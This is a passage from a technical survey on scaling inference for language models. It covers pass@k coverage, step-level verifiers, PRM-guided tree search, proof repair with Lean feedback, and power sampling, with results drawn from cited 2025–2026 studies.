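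The gains may also shrink from one round to the next. If easier prompts gain more in every round, the hardest ones may never become solvable with a practical number of samples. If training removes the only strategy that works on them, later rounds will make them even harder to solve. A developer can watch for this by measuring pass@k after each round on a fixed set of hard prompts kept out of training.

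Repeated training also amplifies a grader's mistakes. In another experiment by Cui and colleagues, the teacher's probabilities favoured long, repetitive responses, although the teacher rarely wrote such responses. By the end of training, 99.4% of the student's responses reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Training only on responses that stayed under the limit reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by about three points.

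## Searching within a response and learning from earlier attempts

Pass@k and the rule that best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely both apply to independent attempts at whole responses. A procedure that checks a solution while the model is still writing it, or lets one attempt use the results of another, can do better with the same model. But it also needs something like a reliable check on unfinished work or useful feedback on failures.

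### Checking each step of a solution

Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3 if the earlier steps are right. A whole response is right with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about once in 169,000 attempts. If every attempt runs to the end, the model writes about 1.69 million steps on average to get one right response. Now suppose a perfect checker tests each step as soon as the model writes it, so the model can redo a wrong step and keep the right ones. Each step then takes 1/0.3 tries on average, and the whole solution takes about 33 tries.

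*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) explains the reduction in computation in terms of coverage. The computation needed when sampling whole responses depends on the ratio of a response's probability under the desired distribution to its probability under the base model, which is 169,000 in this example. With an exact check after each step, it depends on the number of steps multiplied by the ratio for a single step, which is only 3.3.

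Errors in the check quickly reduce the gain. If the check passes every right step and a fraction f of wrong ones, each accepted step is right with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7f), and the probability that the whole solution is right is the tenth power of that. The last column of the table assumes that a perfect final verifier rejects wrong solutions and that the model starts again after each rejection.

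| Wrong steps that pass | Finished solutions that are right | Step samples per right solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 33 |
| 1% | 79% | 41 |
| 5% | 33% | 90 |
| 10% | 12% | 220 |
| 20% | 2.2% | 1,047 |
| 100% (no check) | 0.0006% | 1.69 million |

A check that passes 10% of wrong steps is therefore nearly useless on its own, but very useful alongside a final verifier. Longer solutions are less reliable, and even if only 1% of wrong steps pass, a hundred-step solution is right only 10% of the time. If the check rejects right steps at random, the search takes longer, but if it always rejects the one step that works, the search never succeeds.

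Many tasks have no good way to check each step. Knowing that a step is valid isn't enough, because a valid step can lead to a dead end. The ideal check gives the probability that the base model would finish the solution correctly from that step. Rohatgi and colleagues note that this probability is usually too hard to compute, so developers often train a model to estimate it from the results of completing many partial solutions. In the ten-step example, the model finishes correctly only about once in 51,000 tries even after a correct first step. Almost every completion fails whether the first step was right or wrong, so the check is hardest to learn on the problems where it would help most.

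Backtracking can limit the damage from an imperfect check. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the check's scores lag one step behind, so they don't help in choosing the next step but do show whether the last one was a mistake. Their algorithm, VGB, sometimes deletes the last step instead of adding another, and for a broad class of errors in the check, its accuracy doesn't worsen as responses get longer.

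*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) measured how often a language model produced a correct completion when restarted from just before a mistake it had made. It did so 33% of the time. Deleting the previous eight tokens first raised this to 79%, so the tokens before the mistake were often part of the problem.

### Search with a process reward model

A process reward model is trained to score partial solutions. Beam search extends several partial solutions in several ways each and uses these scores to keep the best results. Monte Carlo tree search instead finishes trial solutions from different points and uses their final scores to decide where to search next.

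*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared these methods with best-of-8 on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matching process reward model. Best-of-8 had an average accuracy of 72.7%, against 71.9% for the better version of beam search and 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated many more tokens, so they would probably have done no better than best-of-8 with the same number of tokens.

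Pass@8 was 79.8%, so the model often produced correct solutions that selection by score missed. A solution's score correlated with its correctness at about 0.5 near the end of the solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-8 relied on the final scores, while beam search also had to use the less reliable early ones.

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. Monte Carlo tree search did best as the generation budget grew, followed by beam search and then best-of-N. The value of step-level search therefore seems to depend on the reward model, the task and the budget. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) tries to make the search less sensitive to bad scores by allowing for plausible errors in the scores when choosing which partial solutions to extend.

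### Revision after feedback

A model can also read its failed attempt, along with an error message, and try to repair it. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested this on difficult theorems in Lean, whose compiler reports why a proof fails. They gave two models four attempts at each theorem and varied the information in the prompt. They also told the model that an earlier proof had failed, except in fresh attempts.

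| Information in the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B, solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| None (fresh attempt) | 45 | 34 |
| Error message | 41 | 30 |
| Own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Own failed proof and error message | 40 | 12 |
| Failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Each model was much less successful when shown its own failed proof, apparently because it tended to repeat that proof. DeepSeek-Prover copied the failed proof exactly in 61% of its new attempts. For Qwen, including the error message reversed most of the drop in success, mainly on problems where the failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean. Feedback can therefore help a model repair a proof even if repair is still no better than starting again.

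The same pattern appeared when Li and Li tested repair, allowing up to 64 attempts, each with access to recent failures and error messages. On 11 problems with ten runs each, Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs with repair and 62.8% with fresh attempts. With so few problems, that difference could be chance. The difference was clearer for DeepSeek-Prover, which succeeded in 24.5% of runs with repair and 75.3% with fresh attempts on its own set of 11 problems.

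These comparisons give both methods the same number of attempts, but repair uses more tokens because the model has to read its earlier work. Qwen read about 9,100 tokens per repair attempt and 115 per fresh attempt. When each run was limited to 200,000 tokens, counting both those read and those generated, repair trailed fresh attempts by 26 points for Qwen and 74 for DeepSeek-Prover. When the limit was 20,000 tokens and only generated tokens counted, Qwen did about equally well with either method.

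Stronger models may make better use of feedback. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of programs with machine-checked proofs, found that the strongest models improved reliably over repeated rounds of repair. For the open models, repair did not clearly beat independent sampling with the same generation budget, and often did worse.

Without a verifier, the model has to judge its own work, and revision can then turn a correct solution into a wrong one. For this reason, when two versions have equal scores, the system in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) chooses the one with fewer revisions. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts with majority voting did better than successive attempts on a recent AIME. Among successive attempts, asking the model to answer again worked better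 than asking it to find and fix its mistakes.

### Attempts that read earlier attempts

Reading earlier attempts may be more useful when solutions can improve gradually. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* on nine mathematical optimization problems, such as maximizing the total radius of 26 circles packed into a square. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem to write programs that searched for good values.

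Gideoni and colleagues compared two methods of generating programs on nine problems. One sampled programs independently and kept the best result. The other repeatedly showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, then asked for new ones. The second method did better on four problems, worse on two, and tied on three. The second method also matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a much more complicated system that evolves programs over many generations, on six of the nine problems. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so small differences could easily be due to luck.

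Reformulating a problem sometimes mattered more than the choice of search method. On one problem, where lower values are better, all three methods improved the previous record only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482 with the same budget.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use neither a verifier nor feedback. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw whole responses from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution:

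$$p_\alpha(y)=\frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{z}p(z)^\alpha},\qquad \alpha>1.$$

Sharpening raises each response's probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1, so probable responses become more probable and improbable ones less so. Lowering the temperature does the same to the probabilities of each next token, but it doesn't account for what may follow that token. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the same response, while another has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three responses, each with an overall probability of 0.2. With α = 2, the first opening is more likely under the sharpened distribution, because 0.4² is greater than 3 × 0.2². At the corresponding temperature of 0.5, the second is more likely, because 0.6² is greater than 0.4².

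Nobody can compute the sum over all responses, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. The model writes a block of text, picks a random position in the response so far, and rewrites everything after it. If y is the current text, y′ is the rewritten one, and q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing that change, the algorithm accepts it with probability

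$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(y')^\alpha\,q(y\mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\,q(y'\mid y)}\right\}.$$

It repeats this ten times before adding the next block. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with α = 4. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
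| Training with GRPO on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on MATH500 and GPQA and beat it on HumanEval, although a low temperature alone gave most of the gain. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than the GRPO model's for every k above 1 and reached the base model's at large k. However, each response took about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, so the base model could have made almost nine ordinary attempts with the same number of tokens.

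Later methods needed less computation. *Power-SMC* (2026), which develops many partial responses in parallel, was about as accurate as the original method and 7 to 40 times faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) also avoided the repeated rewriting and matched or exceeded the original's accuracy.

But Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that these samplers don't reach the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of computation and mostly search for probable responses. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC scored 70.6%, while a simpler search that kept the four most probable of 16 partial responses after every 64 tokens scored 70.0%. When Talwar and colleagues trained the same model to match the sharpened distribution more closely, its responses became far too short, because short texts tend to have higher probabilities.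 Training worked better with the instruction-tuned version, where mild sharpening raised pass@k at large k but stronger sharpening lowered it.

Zhang and colleagues also found smaller benefits in another test. For Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. With eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems and ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling gave no consistent gain on the AIME. Zhang and colleagues' baseline used a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution somewhat, so it was harder to beat than Karan and Du's ordinary sampling.

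Sharpening helps only if right responses tend to be more probable than wrong ones. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines δ as the average log-probability of right responses minus that of wrong ones, with both averages taken under the sharpened distribution. The derivative of the success probability P with respect to α is P(1 − P)δ, so more sharpening raises P when δ is positive and lowers it when δ is negative.

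Sharpening can make majority voting less accurate even when it makes right answers more likely. Suppose three different solutions, each with 10% probability, give the right answer, one solution with 20% probability gives a wrong answer, and the rest of the probability is spread over hundreds of rare wrong answers. The right answer wins the vote by 30% to 20%. Sharpening with α = 2 raises the right answer's share to about 43% but the leading wrong answer's share to about 57%, so pass@k improves while the vote now picks the wrong answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling lowered majority-vote accuracy in seven of nine tests, by up to 18.5 points.

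### What a coverage figure must specify

When attempts depend on one another, the evaluator has to define what counts as one attempt. In Li and Li's repair experiments, only whole runs of up to 64 proofs were independent, so each run has to count as one attempt.

The evaluator also has to state what feedback the system receives. Independent random guesses at an AIME answer, which is an integer from 0 to 999, often miss it even in 1,000 attempts. A system that is told after each guess whether it was right can avoid repeating wrong answers, which guarantees that it finds the right one within 1,000 attempts without doing any mathematics.

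An agent's success can also depend on how many times it can use a tool in each attempt. A question about the nationality of a film's director may need one search to find the director and another to find the nationality. An agent that can search only once per attempt has to know or guess the other fact, however many attempts it makes. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore report pass@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts with at most T rounds of tool use each.

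They used this measure to argue that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do. On 100 questions that needed linked searches, coverage with 64 attempts and five rounds rose from 77% to 81% after training. The trained agent solved five questions that the base agent never solved and failed on one that the base agent solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the evidence for expansion is weak.

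The figure should also come with a total budget that includes any text the system rereads. In the ten-step example, a hundred sampled steps make ten whole responses, and the chance that at least one is right is about 0.006%. With a perfect check after each step, a hundred sampled steps almost always produce a right solution. The model is the same in both cases, so a coverage limit depends on both the model and the procedure for using it.
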